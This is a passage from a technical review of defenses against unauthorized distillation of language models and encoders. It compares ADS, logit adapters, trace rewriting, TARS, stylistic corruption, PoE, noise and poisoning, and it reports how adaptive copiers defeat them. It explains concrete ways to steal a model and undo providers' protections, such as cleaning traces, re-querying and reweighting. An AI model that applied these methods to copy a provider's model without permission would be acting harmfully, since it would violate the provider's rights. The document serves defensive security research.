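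These students still learned from the teacher. To make the student less accurate than it would be without distillation, ADS had to lower the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K by about 20 points, to about 70%. Few customers would accept that loss, though it is far smaller than with temperature sampling, which had to lower the teacher's accuracy to about 20%.

Two further checks support the explanation of why ADS works. Savani and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which kept the size of the disturbance but destroyed its direction. They take the comparison with the original scores as evidence that the gradients carry useful information. They also tracked the student during training. Its loss fell on the ADS traces but rose on held-out traces, so the student was learning the traces, and what it learned hurt its performance.

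The results were broadly similar when all three models were from the Qwen family or all three from the Llama family. Computing the inner product exactly gave about the same protection as the two-copy estimate but made sampling around eight times slower. The estimate still requires two proxy runs per token, which doubles the computation when the proxy is about half the teacher's size.

### Damage to the traces

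The teacher's measured accuracy does not reflect much of what ADS does to its text. When a trace ends, the test appends a phrase that introduces the final answer and lets the model write up to 32 more tokens. A teacher can therefore score well even if no user would want to read its trace.

Savani and colleagues print example traces at several levels of teacher accuracy. At 82.0%, a sound solution to a problem about saving for a wallet ended with "Stingy Betty" and a stray "beverage". At 70.8%, a trace opened with repetitions of "fiber" and an apology that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, followed by a solution to the problem. At 28.4%, a trace had long runs of "rodents" and Chinese characters, but the teacher still gave the right answer after the appended phrase. High-temperature traces at about 80% and 70% accuracy remained readable, though one contained wrong arithmetic.

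Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, counted about 600 repeated tokens per ADS trace and classed about 59% of the text as degenerate. But some of their tests used very strong ADS settings. On GSM8K, even their weakest setting cut the teacher's accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%, which no company would accept. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, used a weaker setting on another teacher, Gemma-3-12B, and still found repetition loops in 10.4% of responses and no final answer in 19.5%.

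The invented example suggests why this happens. The formula puts no upper limit on $\hat\Delta$, so a very unlikely token can have an enormous score. The formula also has no term that measures whether the sentence still makes sense.

### The same calculation for a classifier

ADS-C, a 2026 variant, applies the method to classifiers. The main difference is that a classifier returns all its probabilities, whereas a text generator uses its probabilities to draw one token. The effect on a student can be derived from Savani and colleagues' equations without an experiment.

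Suppose the proxy trains on returned probabilities $q_j$, one for each class $j$. The gradient of its loss is then an average over the classes, weighted by $q_j$, so one small step changes the downstream loss by approximately

$$\eta\sum_j q_j\,\hat\Delta_j$$

The defender wants this sum to be large while $q$ stays close to the teacher's true probabilities $p$. Maximizing $\sum_j q_j\hat\Delta_j - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ gives

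$$q_j \propto p_j\,e^{\lambda\hat\Delta_j}$$

which is the ADS rule at a temperature of 1. For a given closeness to the teacher's probabilities, no other choice does more estimated harm in a single training step.

If the three tokens in the table were classes, the teacher's true probabilities would give a weighted sum of −0.17, and the proxy would improve. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the returned probabilities become 49.2%, 45.9% and 4.9%, and the sum rises to 0.46 while the top class stays the same. Above about $\lambda = 0.12$, the top class changes, so the classifier gives a wrong label. The owner can keep all labels unchanged by reducing $\lambda$ for any input where the top class would otherwise change.

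A classifier lacks one advantage of ADS. Savani and colleagues criticize earlier defenses for being static, because when a model always returns the same vector for the same input, a copier can collect input-output pairs and learn to reverse the distortion. Drawing tokens at random makes this harder. A classifier that returns $q$ directly has no randomness, so a copier who could estimate $\lambda\hat\Delta_j$ could subtract it.

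### Building the defense into the model

A company can avoid running a proxy for every token by training the defense into the teacher. DOGe (defensive output generation; Li et al., 2025) fine-tunes the teacher's final layer with an objective that rewards text from which a proxy student learns badly. The teacher then generates at its normal speed, but its owner can't change the strength of the defense without retraining.

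Other groups have found DOGe hard to tune. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, ran the official code on GSM8K, and teacher accuracy collapsed to about 31% in some runs. In the usable versions, teachers scored 83% to 87% and students scored 55% to 57%, about as good as ADS in the same tests. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that DOGe lengthened Gemma-3-12B's average response from 247 to 1,465 tokens. One student still reached 91% on GSM8K because the defense damaged only the later parts of the responses.

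Dao and colleagues leave the teacher's own weights alone and train a small network, called an adapter, that adds a correction to its logits:

$$z' = z + \delta A(h)$$

$A(h)$ is the correction computed from the teacher's last activation $h$, and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the correction's strength. The owner can change $\delta$ at any time.

During training, a proxy student takes one temporary step that makes it worse at imitating the teacher's traces. The adapter learns to move the teacher's probabilities toward those of this worsened proxy, most strongly where the proxy is uncertain. This resembles ADS, except that the adapter uses only the proxy's 50 most likely tokens, which should keep out most nonsense. Two other loss terms keep the altered probabilities close to the teacher's original ones and to a prediction read from one of the teacher's middle layers, which helps keep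 the text fluent.

The two aims can conflict, so Dao and colleagues adjust their balance at every step. If $g_u$ is the gradient that preserves the teacher's usefulness and $g_a$ the one that harms the student, training follows $g_u + w g_a$, with

$$w = \max\left(0,\ \kappa - \frac{\langle g_u, g_a\rangle}{\lVert g_a\rVert^2}\right)$$

This is provably the smallest change to $g_u$ that still guarantees the amount of progress against the student set by $\kappa$. If $g_u$ already makes enough progress, $w$ is zero.

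The table gives their GSM8K results, averaged over three runs. A language model graded fluency from 1 to 100, ignoring whether the mathematics was right. The student scored 43.5% without distillation.

| Method | Teacher | Student | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 89.4% | 56.1% | 97.5 |
| Adapter | 79.9% | 47.7% | 87.5 |
| Adapter | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79.3 |
| ADS | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96.4 |
| ADS | 79.1% | 50.8% | 64.5 |
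| ADS | 66.3% | 40.4% | 36.6 |
| Temperature | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97.3 |
| Temperature | 59.8% | 56.1% | 37.4 |

The adapter's clearest advantage over ADS is fluency. It protects better than ADS by about three or four points at the first two strengths, but the difference at the third is too uncertain to show an advantage. At 89% teacher accuracy, where a company would want to operate, the student trained on the adapter's text scored only 1.4 points lower than one trained on text from a teacher whose only defense was ordinary sampling noise. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

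Protection also depended on which student the copier trained. With Qwen2.5-3B instead of Llama-3.2-3B, the student scored 67.7% at the strongest adapter setting, while the defended teacher scored 65.1%. A copier can therefore end up with a better model than the one the company is serving. Qwen2.5-3B may already have been good at these problems, though, so we can't tell from its score how much it learned from the traces.

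### Editing the finished trace

A third group of methods lets the teacher write normally and edits the reasoning trace before the user sees it. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) look for features of the trace that matter to a student model but not to a human reader. Their method, PART, removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and puts each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that supports it.

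The case for removing self-talk comes from the size of the training signal. If a student gives probability $p_i$ to token $i$, and $y$ is the token the teacher actually wrote, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

With only two possible tokens, this is 0.02 when the student gives the teacher's token a 90% chance and 1.62 when that chance is 10%. Tokens the student considers unlikely therefore have the most influence on what it learns. Ding and colleagues found that students persistently gave self-talk lower probabilities than other tokens, so words with almost no content had a large influence on training.

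The reordering, which puts a conclusion before its proof, exploits a different weakness. A language model can do only limited computation per token, so it struggles to produce a conclusion before it has written the steps. A person can still read the text easily in this order.

PART cut the score of a student with 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 54.17% to 46.88%. This is a loss of about two of the 30 problems, and the student remained a capable model. In a study with 31 participants, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries.

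*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the inventors of the nasty teacher) uses a second language model to rewrite the trace so that it is bad for training but keeps its meaning and answer. In the best version, a model searches for the wording of the rewriting instruction. It proposes several instructions, proxy students train on the traces each one produces, and each instruction is scored by how much accuracy the students lose. The model then receives the scores and proposes new instructions. The same kind of rewriting can also plant a watermark.

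This rewriting had the largest effect of any method here. Students' accuracy fell below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, as much as 61% lower than after training on the original traces. The rewriting also raised the teacher's accuracy by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. Ma and colleagues also tried using gradients to change tokens, as ADS does, but this worked less well than written instructions.

The teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter, a much larger model, corrected its mistakes. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, while the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion. A company protecting its most capable model has no better model to do the rewriting, so it could not expect the same gain. A weaker rewriter might introduce errors.

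Hartman and colleagues delete sentences instead of rewriting them. Their method, TARS, looks for thought anchors, which are sentences with an unusually strong influence on the rest of a trace. It finds them using attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Some parts of the model repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences, and TARS scores each sentence by how much of this attention it receives from later ones. It removes expressions of uncertainty first, then planning and self-checking. It never removes the problem statement or the final answer.

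On MATH, the teacher's accuracy was 54.7% at every setting, while the student's accuracy fell as TARS removed more sentences. Hartman and colleagues deleted random sentences as a control and report that the effect was specific to thought anchors.

TARS edits the trace only after the teacher has found the answer, so the teacher's accuracy can't change, even if the trace becomes less useful. A language model rated the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness. It gave the original MATH traces 4.62, those missing up to five sentences 4.34, and those missing up to 30 sentences 2.56. The shorter GSM8K traces fell from 4.89 to 1.06, by which point the user was getting little more than an answer.

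### Changing the style

Ngo and Chattopadhyay's stylistic corruption uses steering vectors, a research tool, as a defense by pushing the teacher's text into a style that students learn poorly from. The "distractor" style digresses into an unrelated problem before returning to the question. The "dead-end" style starts with a wrong method, "jargon" uses dense technical vocabulary, and "scratchpad" is informal prose that reads like someone thinking aloud.

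They compute each style's vector from 200 pairs of ordinary and styled answers, scale it to length one to give $\hat v$, and add it in proportion to the length of the current activation $a$:

$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert\,\hat v$$

The scaling keeps the push from weakening where activations are large. A secret key and details of the request determine the style, so someone copying the model may get a different style when they repeat a question.

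With the four styles mixed equally, three of the four students lost about 9% to 11% on GSM8K, and Qwen3-8B, the strongest, lost 6% to 7%. The teacher's accuracy hardly changed. With the distractor style alone, one student lost up to 32%. A copier can undo the effect by having a capable language model rewrite the traces in plain prose.

The method is also meant to alter answers only for users flagged as copiers, which requires a separate detector that Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not build. In a simulation where the defense altered half or fewer of the student's training answers, the student did about as well as with no defense.

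### What each method costs, and where it works

The running times in the table come from different teachers and computers, so they indicate scale rather than an exact ranking. Dao and colleagues timed ADS and the adapter, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay timed DOGe and stylistic corruption.

| Method | What changes | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| ADS | The choice of each token | Two proxy runs per token; about 3.5 times the normal time |
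| DOGe | The teacher's final layer | Fine-tuning; about 5.5 times the normal time, because of longer answers |
| Logit adapter | A correction added to the logits | Training the adapter; about 22% more time |
| PART | The wording and order of the trace | A small rewriting model; about 4% more computation |
| Trace rewriting | The whole trace | A large model must rewrite every trace |
| TARS | Sentences removed from the trace | One more teacher run over each trace |
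| Stylistic corruption | Activations during writing | About 18% more time, plus a detector |

None of these drawbacks rules a method out, and the less demanding methods would be practical for a large service. It is less certain that they protect every kind of task. Jiang's *DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine defense configurations and, according to Hartman and colleagues, found that their effectiveness varied by task. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that their own method had a much weaker effect on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended mathematics. They suggest that the listed options help a student find the answer.

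Dao and colleagues' results also vary by benchmark. On GSM8K, the strongest settings of ADS and the adapter left the student scoring lower than it did without distillation, but no setting of either did so on MATH or MMLU. On MMLU, the student scored 25.6% without distillation and at least 43.6% after training on defended traces. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the undistilled student may have failed to answer in the required format, and some of the gain may have come from learning that format.

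## Testing text defenses against students that adapt

Savani and colleagues tested ADS, which steers a teacher toward tokens that should harm a student, against a copier who asked each question once and trained on the answers unchanged. Most other text defenses have faced the same easy test. A real copier can clean up the text, ask the same question again, give more weight to the better answers, or train the student further by other means. A student is adaptive if its owner does any of this. Three groups tested text defenses against adaptive students in 2026, and all three found ADS weaker than it had looked.

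### Specifying the attacker

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that any claim about whether a defense works must specify what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker with three parameters, $(Q, D, P)$. The query budget $Q$ is the total number of calls the attacker can make to the teacher. The data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile $P$ covers what users can send, what the provider does to the answer, and what users get back.

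| Part of the interface profile | Examples |
|---|---|
| Input | Prompts, earlier turns of a conversation, sampling settings, the opening words of the answer |
| Provider's processing | Safety filters, cutting off long answers, summarizing the reasoning trace |
| Output | Text, token probabilities, records of the tools the model used |

The two budgets are separate because good prompts take a lot of work to write, while an extra call costs little. A copier with $Q > D$ can send each prompt several times, and one with $Q < D$ has to choose which prompts to send. Neither budget counts work on the copier's own computers, such as cleaning text or training the student, because the provider can't limit it.

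Most earlier tests assumed that $Q = D$ and that only text went in and out. Real interfaces vary and change over time. For example, DeepSeek lets users write the opening words of an answer, while Anthropic removed that option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Activations returned to an outside researcher would be another output channel, and any rounding or noise the provider added to them would count as processing. This extends the framework and is not one of Libon and colleagues' results. It implies that a text defense that works when users receive only text may fail when they also receive activations. ADS, for example, changes which token the teacher writes but not the activation that produced it.

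### Cleaning the text and asking again

Libon and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test of ADS with the original three models and 5,231 questions. They focused on settings where the teacher still answered at least 70% of the questions correctly. At the bottom of that range, the student in the original test had done worse with distillation than without it.

The first test kept the original assumptions of one query per question and text only. A simple program deleted the repetitions in ADS traces, and students trained on the cleaned traces beat the undistilled student at every setting in the range. This made the teacher worth copying again without extra queries.

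Other kinds of cleaning gave mixed results. The best method used an outside language model to pick out the stray tokens for deletion, after which student accuracy fell only about as much as teacher accuracy. Discarding traces with wrong answers barely helped, and removing tokens to which the student assigned low probability made things worse. Deletion works because the stray tokens ADS leaves are easy to spot. It should help less against a defense whose text stays fluent, such as the logit adapter of Dao and colleagues, which was not part of these tests.

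Next, the copier got a larger query budget and repeated each question the teacher got wrong, up to two more times. With twice as many queries as questions, students at the three weakest ADS settings did almost as well as students of a teacher defended only by ordinary sampling noise.

Libon and colleagues justify giving the copier extra queries on the grounds that a defense which makes the teacher less accurate also makes honest customers ask again. They argue that a copier should therefore get at least as many queries as a customer would need. If the teacher answers every question correctly 70% of the time, a customer needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$ attempts on average to get a correct answer, and more if some questions are much harder than others. With a query budget set this way, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings too.

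GSM8K comes with an answer key, however, so the copier knew which questions to repeat. Someone copying a model's legal analysis or research ideas could still delete repetitions, but would often have no answer key, so extra queries would help less.

In the last test, the interface also let the copier supply the first word of each answer. This raised student accuracy by roughly five more percentage points, and with the larger budgets the student recovered almost fully across the whole range. The ADS formula helps to explain why one word matters so much. Token $b$ overtakes the teacher's first choice $a$ only if

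$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} < \tau\lambda\,(\hat\Delta_b-\hat\Delta_a)$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the teacher's probabilities and $\hat\Delta$ is each token's estimated harm to the student. In the earlier invented example, the teacher gave "So" 60% and "Next" 38%, and their scores differed by 3.85. "Next" takes the lead once $\lambda$ passes 0.12. If the teacher had given them 95% and 4%, $\lambda$ would have to pass 0.82. A confident teacher is hard to push off course, and Libon and colleagues found that fixing the first word made the teacher more confident about the words that followed.

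### Distillation as a game

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, ask what the best possible adaptation would be, given a fixed set of answers. They treat distillation as a game in which the teacher's owner moves first:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

Here $v(x,y)$, the value of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, is how much the answer helps a student that trains on it. The owner chooses the distribution of released answers, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, which has to stay close to the teacher's original distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The copier then chooses how much weight to give each released answer but can't add new ones. The resulting effective distribution, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, has to stay close to $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. KL divergence measures closeness in both cases.

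If each side's opponent stays fixed, the best choices are

$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda v}, \qquad \pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\,e^{\eta v}$$

The owner makes valuable answers rarer, and the copier gives them more weight. ADS approximately follows the owner's rule, estimating $v$ from the gradients of a proxy student.

Putting one formula into the other gives a result that Allouah and colleagues do not state:

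$$\pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)v}$$

If the defender and the copier measure value the same way, the copier can cancel the defense by setting $\eta=\lambda$, and the student in effect trains on the original teacher. An invented example with three possible answers and $\lambda = 1$ shows how.

| | Useful answer, $v=1$ | Neutral answer, $v=0$ | Harmful answer, $v=-1$ |
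|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Released answers | 17.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Student's weights, $\eta=0.5$ | 32.5% | 32.2% | 35.3% |
| Student's weights, $\eta=1$ | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

A real copier can't cancel the defense this exactly, because it has to estimate $v$ and has a limited number of answers. If the defense makes a useful answer so rare that it never appears in the sample, no weighting can recover it.

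### A cheaper defense and a harder test

The same formulas also suggested a new defense. Instead of estimating value from gradients, Allouah and colleagues count an answer as valuable when the teacher finds it much more likely than a small proxy student does. With that measure, and with $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda$ for the strength of the defense, the owner's rule becomes

$$p(\text{token}) \propto p_T(\text{token})^{1-\gamma}\; p_S(\text{token})^{\gamma}$$

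where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for the next token and $p_S$ is the proxy's. They call this a product of experts (PoE), an established name for combining models by multiplying their probabilities. It requires only one proxy run per token.

PoE gives a token a high probability only if neither model gives it a very low one. In the earlier example, ADS at high strength raised the probability of the nonsense word "Fiber" from 2% to 60%. If the proxy gave "Fiber" 1.1%, PoE with $\gamma=0.65$ would lower it to about 1.4%.

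Allouah and colleagues then tested both defenses with the same three models that Savani and colleagues had used. For each teacher, they trained two students on identical traces: a passive student that weighted all traces equally, and an adaptive student that gave more weight to traces that seemed likely to improve its task performance. The adaptive student made no extra queries and did not clean the traces. The accuracies are averages over three runs, and the passive scores on GSM8K are rounded to whole numbers.

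| Task | Defense | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1.0× |
| MATH | ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, ADS lowered the teacher's score by 5 points and the passive student's by 23, but it lowered the adaptive student's by only about 5. PoE lowered the teacher's score by about 6 points and the adaptive student's by about 7. Few companies would make their own product worse to make a competitor's copy worse by a roughly equal amount.

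The trade-off was better on MATH, where ADS lowered the teacher's score by less than a point and the adaptive student's by almost two. But in a separate experiment, the same student model scored 11.3% when trained only on questions and final answers. The passive student of the ADS teacher scored below that and the adaptive student scored above it, although the adaptive student's lead is only about twice the standard error.

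Reweighting traces helped the student much more than removing bad ones. When Allouah and colleagues removed every trace with long repetitions or characters from an unexpected script, the passive student of an ADS teacher gained 2.6 points. The adaptive student, which used reweighting and trained on all the traces, scored another 15.7 points higher. Libon and colleagues did get large gains from cleaning, probably because they deleted only the repeated passages and kept the sound reasoning around them.

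PoE has practical advantages over ADS besides speed. A language model that graded how easily a reader could check each trace rated PoE's traces higher, and its grades agreed well with a person's on a sample of 30. PoE was also easier to set up. When a proxy half the size replaced the original and the setting stayed the same, the ADS teacher's accuracy fell to 21.4%, while the PoE teacher still reached 78.0%. PoE's weakness is that its formula pulls the teacher toward a much smaller model. On tasks that only the large model can do, it would suppress the answers customers are paying for.

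Allouah and colleagues also examined the trace rewriting of Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, which had the largest reported effect of the text defenses. In the public training data for the optimized version on GSM8K, rewriting had cut the median trace from 240 words to 2, so the student trained on little more than the answers. That student scored 8.6% in the original study, and Allouah and colleagues' student scored 3.4% on GSM8K when it trained on answers alone. Much of the protection probably comes from removing the reasoning, which a company could do more simply by hiding the trace.

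### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A laboratory that copies a reasoning model through distillation will probably train the copy further, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the damage from ADS survives this step.

Their main student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with a teacher three times its size. They used ADS at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. They then tested the first two strengths again with Llama-3.2-3B as the student and a larger teacher. The table gives average student accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

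| Training traces | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| ADS, 10% teacher loss | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| ADS, 30% teacher loss | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| ADS, 86% teacher loss | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

Reinforcement learning undid the defense's damage to the Qwen student at every setting except the strongest. At the 30% setting, the student started reinforcement learning more than 7 points behind a student of the undefended teacher and finished slightly ahead. The strongest setting also removed 86% of the teacher's own accuracy, which made the teacher useless to customers.

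But the Qwen student that skipped distillation and went straight to reinforcement learning reached 40.3%, almost the same as the others. Distillation added little on average, so the averages don't show that the defenses failed. Minerva Math, one of the three problem sets, gives better evidence. There, distillation from the undefended teacher raised the final score from 36.9% to 39.4%, and the students of the two more lightly defended teachers kept nearly all of that gain.

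The Llama results point the other way. Distillation from the undefended teacher added 3.6 points after reinforcement learning, but students of the ADS-defended teachers ended up 2 to 3 points below the student that skipped distillation. At the 10% setting, the gap to the undefended teacher's student grew from 1.4 points before reinforcement learning to 5.6 points after it. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the defense had just produced a worse teacher. That may be right, but the owner would still have prevented a useful copy. Their stronger objection is that probably no company would accept even a 10% relative loss in performance.

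Their explanation of how a student can recover starts from the chance of getting at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, that chance is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A student that is right only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make that answer more common, but if the student is never right, there is no correct answer to reinforce. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raises pass@$k$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts, for large $k$. Distillation may therefore help mainly by letting the student solve hard problems occasionally, and a defense can reduce the student's accuracy without removing that benefit.

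The same argument applies to the defense companies use most, hiding the reasoning trace and showing a summary. Javaheri and colleagues trained students on reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries and final answers. With an open teacher, these students did worse at first than students trained on the full traces, but on harder problems the gap had almost closed after reinforcement learning. A small gap reappeared after a second round of training. The final results were similar for summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Training on reasoning that the weak model wrote without the summaries did not help, so the useful information must have come from the teachers.

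### How much protection is enough

All of these experiments used small models and mathematics problems with known answers. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to run reinforcement learning on models with more than 3 billion parameters, and Libon and colleagues used a student of about that size. It is unclear whether this favors the defense or the student. A stronger student may be better at ignoring nonsense. But the most valuable things to copy from a leading model are solutions that the student would never find by itself, and for those $p$ may be close to zero. If a defense kept such solutions out of the traces, the student could not easily learn them through reinforcement learning.

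Defenders can also settle for making copying more expensive, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay present their stylistic corruption as a cheap deterrent of this kind. A copier whose account is blocked knows to open another one. If the provider secretly serves altered answers instead, the copier pays for the data and may discover the problem only after training a student on it.

The added cost of adapting depends on the copier. Doubling the queries, as in Libon and colleagues' test, would turn the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleges into 32 million. That would cost twice as much and give the provider twice as much suspicious traffic to notice. The extra traffic matters because Javaheri and colleagues place their hopes in defenses that examine many related queries together. Deleting repetitions costs almost nothing, however, and a laboratory that already plans to use reinforcement learning gets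 its effect at no extra cost. A careful copier could also train a student on a small first batch to find out early whether the data was any good.

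## Degrading the vectors that an encoder returns

Some companies sell access to an encoder, a network that turns an image or a passage of text into a vector called an embedding. Similar inputs get similar embeddings, so a customer can send a few thousand labelled photographs, collect the embeddings and train a small classifier on them. An embedding usually comes from one of the encoder's last layers, so it is the closest thing to an activation that companies already sell. Tests of encoder defenses are therefore the closest available evidence on protecting activations, although most of them used images.

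### The price of a copy

In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) copied an image encoder by training a student model to produce the same embeddings as the original for a set of unlabelled images. To save queries, they also trained the student on flipped, cropped and recoloured versions of each image, using the embedding of the unaltered image as the target. This works because encoders of this kind learn to give an image and its altered versions similar embeddings. Copying a commercial encoder from Clarifai took 5,000 queries and cost $16. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 95% as accurate as those built on the original.

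Embeddings also reveal more than a classifier's probabilities do. In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) used a classifier's probabilities to train a student copy, which reached 35.9% accuracy. When they used embeddings to copy the classifier's encoder instead, the student reached 50.0%. Their attack, Cont-Steal, also pushes apart the student's embeddings of different images. In another test, this raised the student's accuracy from 45.7% to 71.4%.

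### Rounding, truncation, noise and poisoning

The simplest representation defenses degrade every user's vectors in the same way. Rounding keeps only a few decimal places of each entry. Truncation, also called top-$k$, keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The provider can also add random noise of a fixed strength.

Poisoning chooses the disturbance deliberately. The provider trains a proxy student, as in ADS. For each image $x$, it then looks for the small change $\delta$ that moves the returned vector as far as possible from the vector the proxy would produce:

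$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ d\big(f_t(x)+\delta,\ f_s(x)\big)+\lambda\, d\big(f_t(x)+\delta,\ f_s(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $f_t$ is the encoder being protected, $f_s$ is the proxy, $\tilde x$ is an altered version of the image, and $d$ measures distance. The limit $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the defense, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the altered image.

Liu and colleagues tested rounding, truncation and poisoning on two encoders with 512-entry embeddings. One encoder was trained on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and the other on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in percent on a set of German traffic signs, for a customer using the defended encoder and for someone using a copy of it.

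| Defense | STL-10 encoder, customer | STL-10 encoder, copy | CIFAR-10 encoder, customer | CIFAR-10 encoder, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.97 | 74.57 | 80.67 | 79.43 |
| Two decimals | 74.62 | 75.69 | 80.50 | 79.08 |
| One decimal | 66.25 | 75.10 | 72.87 | 77.05 |
| Largest 50 entries | 67.93 | 72.68 | 72.57 | 74.48 |
| Largest 10 entries | 48.67 | 63.44 | 56.59 | 61.39 |
| Poisoning, $\epsilon=3$ | 73.59 | 73.70 | 82.43 | 71.12 |
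| Poisoning, $\epsilon=10$ | 48.28 | 53.41 | 66.91 | 57.56 |

Rounding and truncation hurt the customer more than the copier. When the vectors kept only one decimal place, the STL-10 encoder's customer lost almost nine points of accuracy, while the copy lost none. Sha and colleagues found the same imbalance when they added noise. As they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 10, the copy's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 41.0%, but the defended encoder's own accuracy fell from 73.4% to 9.8%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

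A short derivation, which is not a published result, explains why noise does so little to a student. Let $u$ be the true embedding, $v$ the student's, and $n$ the noise, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ entries. The student's expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u+n-v\rVert^2=\lVert u-v\rVert^2+d\,\sigma^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the student, so with enough data the student still learns to produce $u$. Once trained, it computes its own embeddings without noise. The customer, however, has to classify each new photograph from a single noisy vector, and a researcher using a probe would have the same difficulty.

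Poisoning can do better because its disturbances don't average out to zero. At $\epsilon=3$, the copy of the CIFAR-10 encoder lost eight points while the customer lost nothing. This result doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' conclusion that poisoning harms copies only by harming the encoder itself. It is still a weak basis for a defense, because the gap disappeared with the STL-10 encoder and the provider in these tests knew the copier's exact training settings, which a real provider would have to guess.

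*Refine, Discriminate and Align* (2023) later repeated the tests of the three simpler methods and introduced an attack that crops each image into patches and uses the average of their embeddings as the training target. Noise again harmed the customer more than the copier, strong truncation badly damaged the encoder, and rounding hardly affected either side.

### Noise that grows with coverage

If a fixed disturbance hurts every user, the provider could try to disturb only the embeddings that copiers receive. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) bases such a defense on how much of the embedding space a user's queries cover. A customer who sorts photographs of clothing needs embeddings from one small region of that space, while someone copying the whole encoder needs embeddings from all over it.

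B4B measures this range with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. In a common version, the provider draws 12 random directions and records whether each embedding has a positive or negative component along each one. The 12 signs determine the embedding's bucket, so there are $2^{12}=4{,}096$ possible buckets. The provider tracks which buckets each account has filled, and the account's coverage $c$ is the fraction filled.

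The number of buckets needs tuning. With 256 buckets, about 50,000 varied images filled them all. With 16,384, coverage never passed 40%. At 4,096 buckets, Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary customers' datasets filled less than 30% after 50,000 queries, while images from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, filled about 80% after 100,000 queries.

The provider then adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation depends on the coverage:

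$$\sigma(c)=\lambda\left[\exp\left(\frac{c}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)-1\right]$$

The provider picks a coverage $\beta$ at which the noise should reach a strength of about $\alpha$, and a small $\lambda$ keeps the curve flat near zero. Dubiński and colleagues used $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\lambda=10^{-6}$. The ratio $\alpha/\lambda$ is then a million, and the formula becomes

$$\sigma(c)=10^{-6}\left(10^{7.5c}-1\right)$$

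At 30% coverage, the exponent is 2.25 and the noise is $10^{-6}\times(177.8-1)$, or about 0.0002.

| Coverage | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1 |

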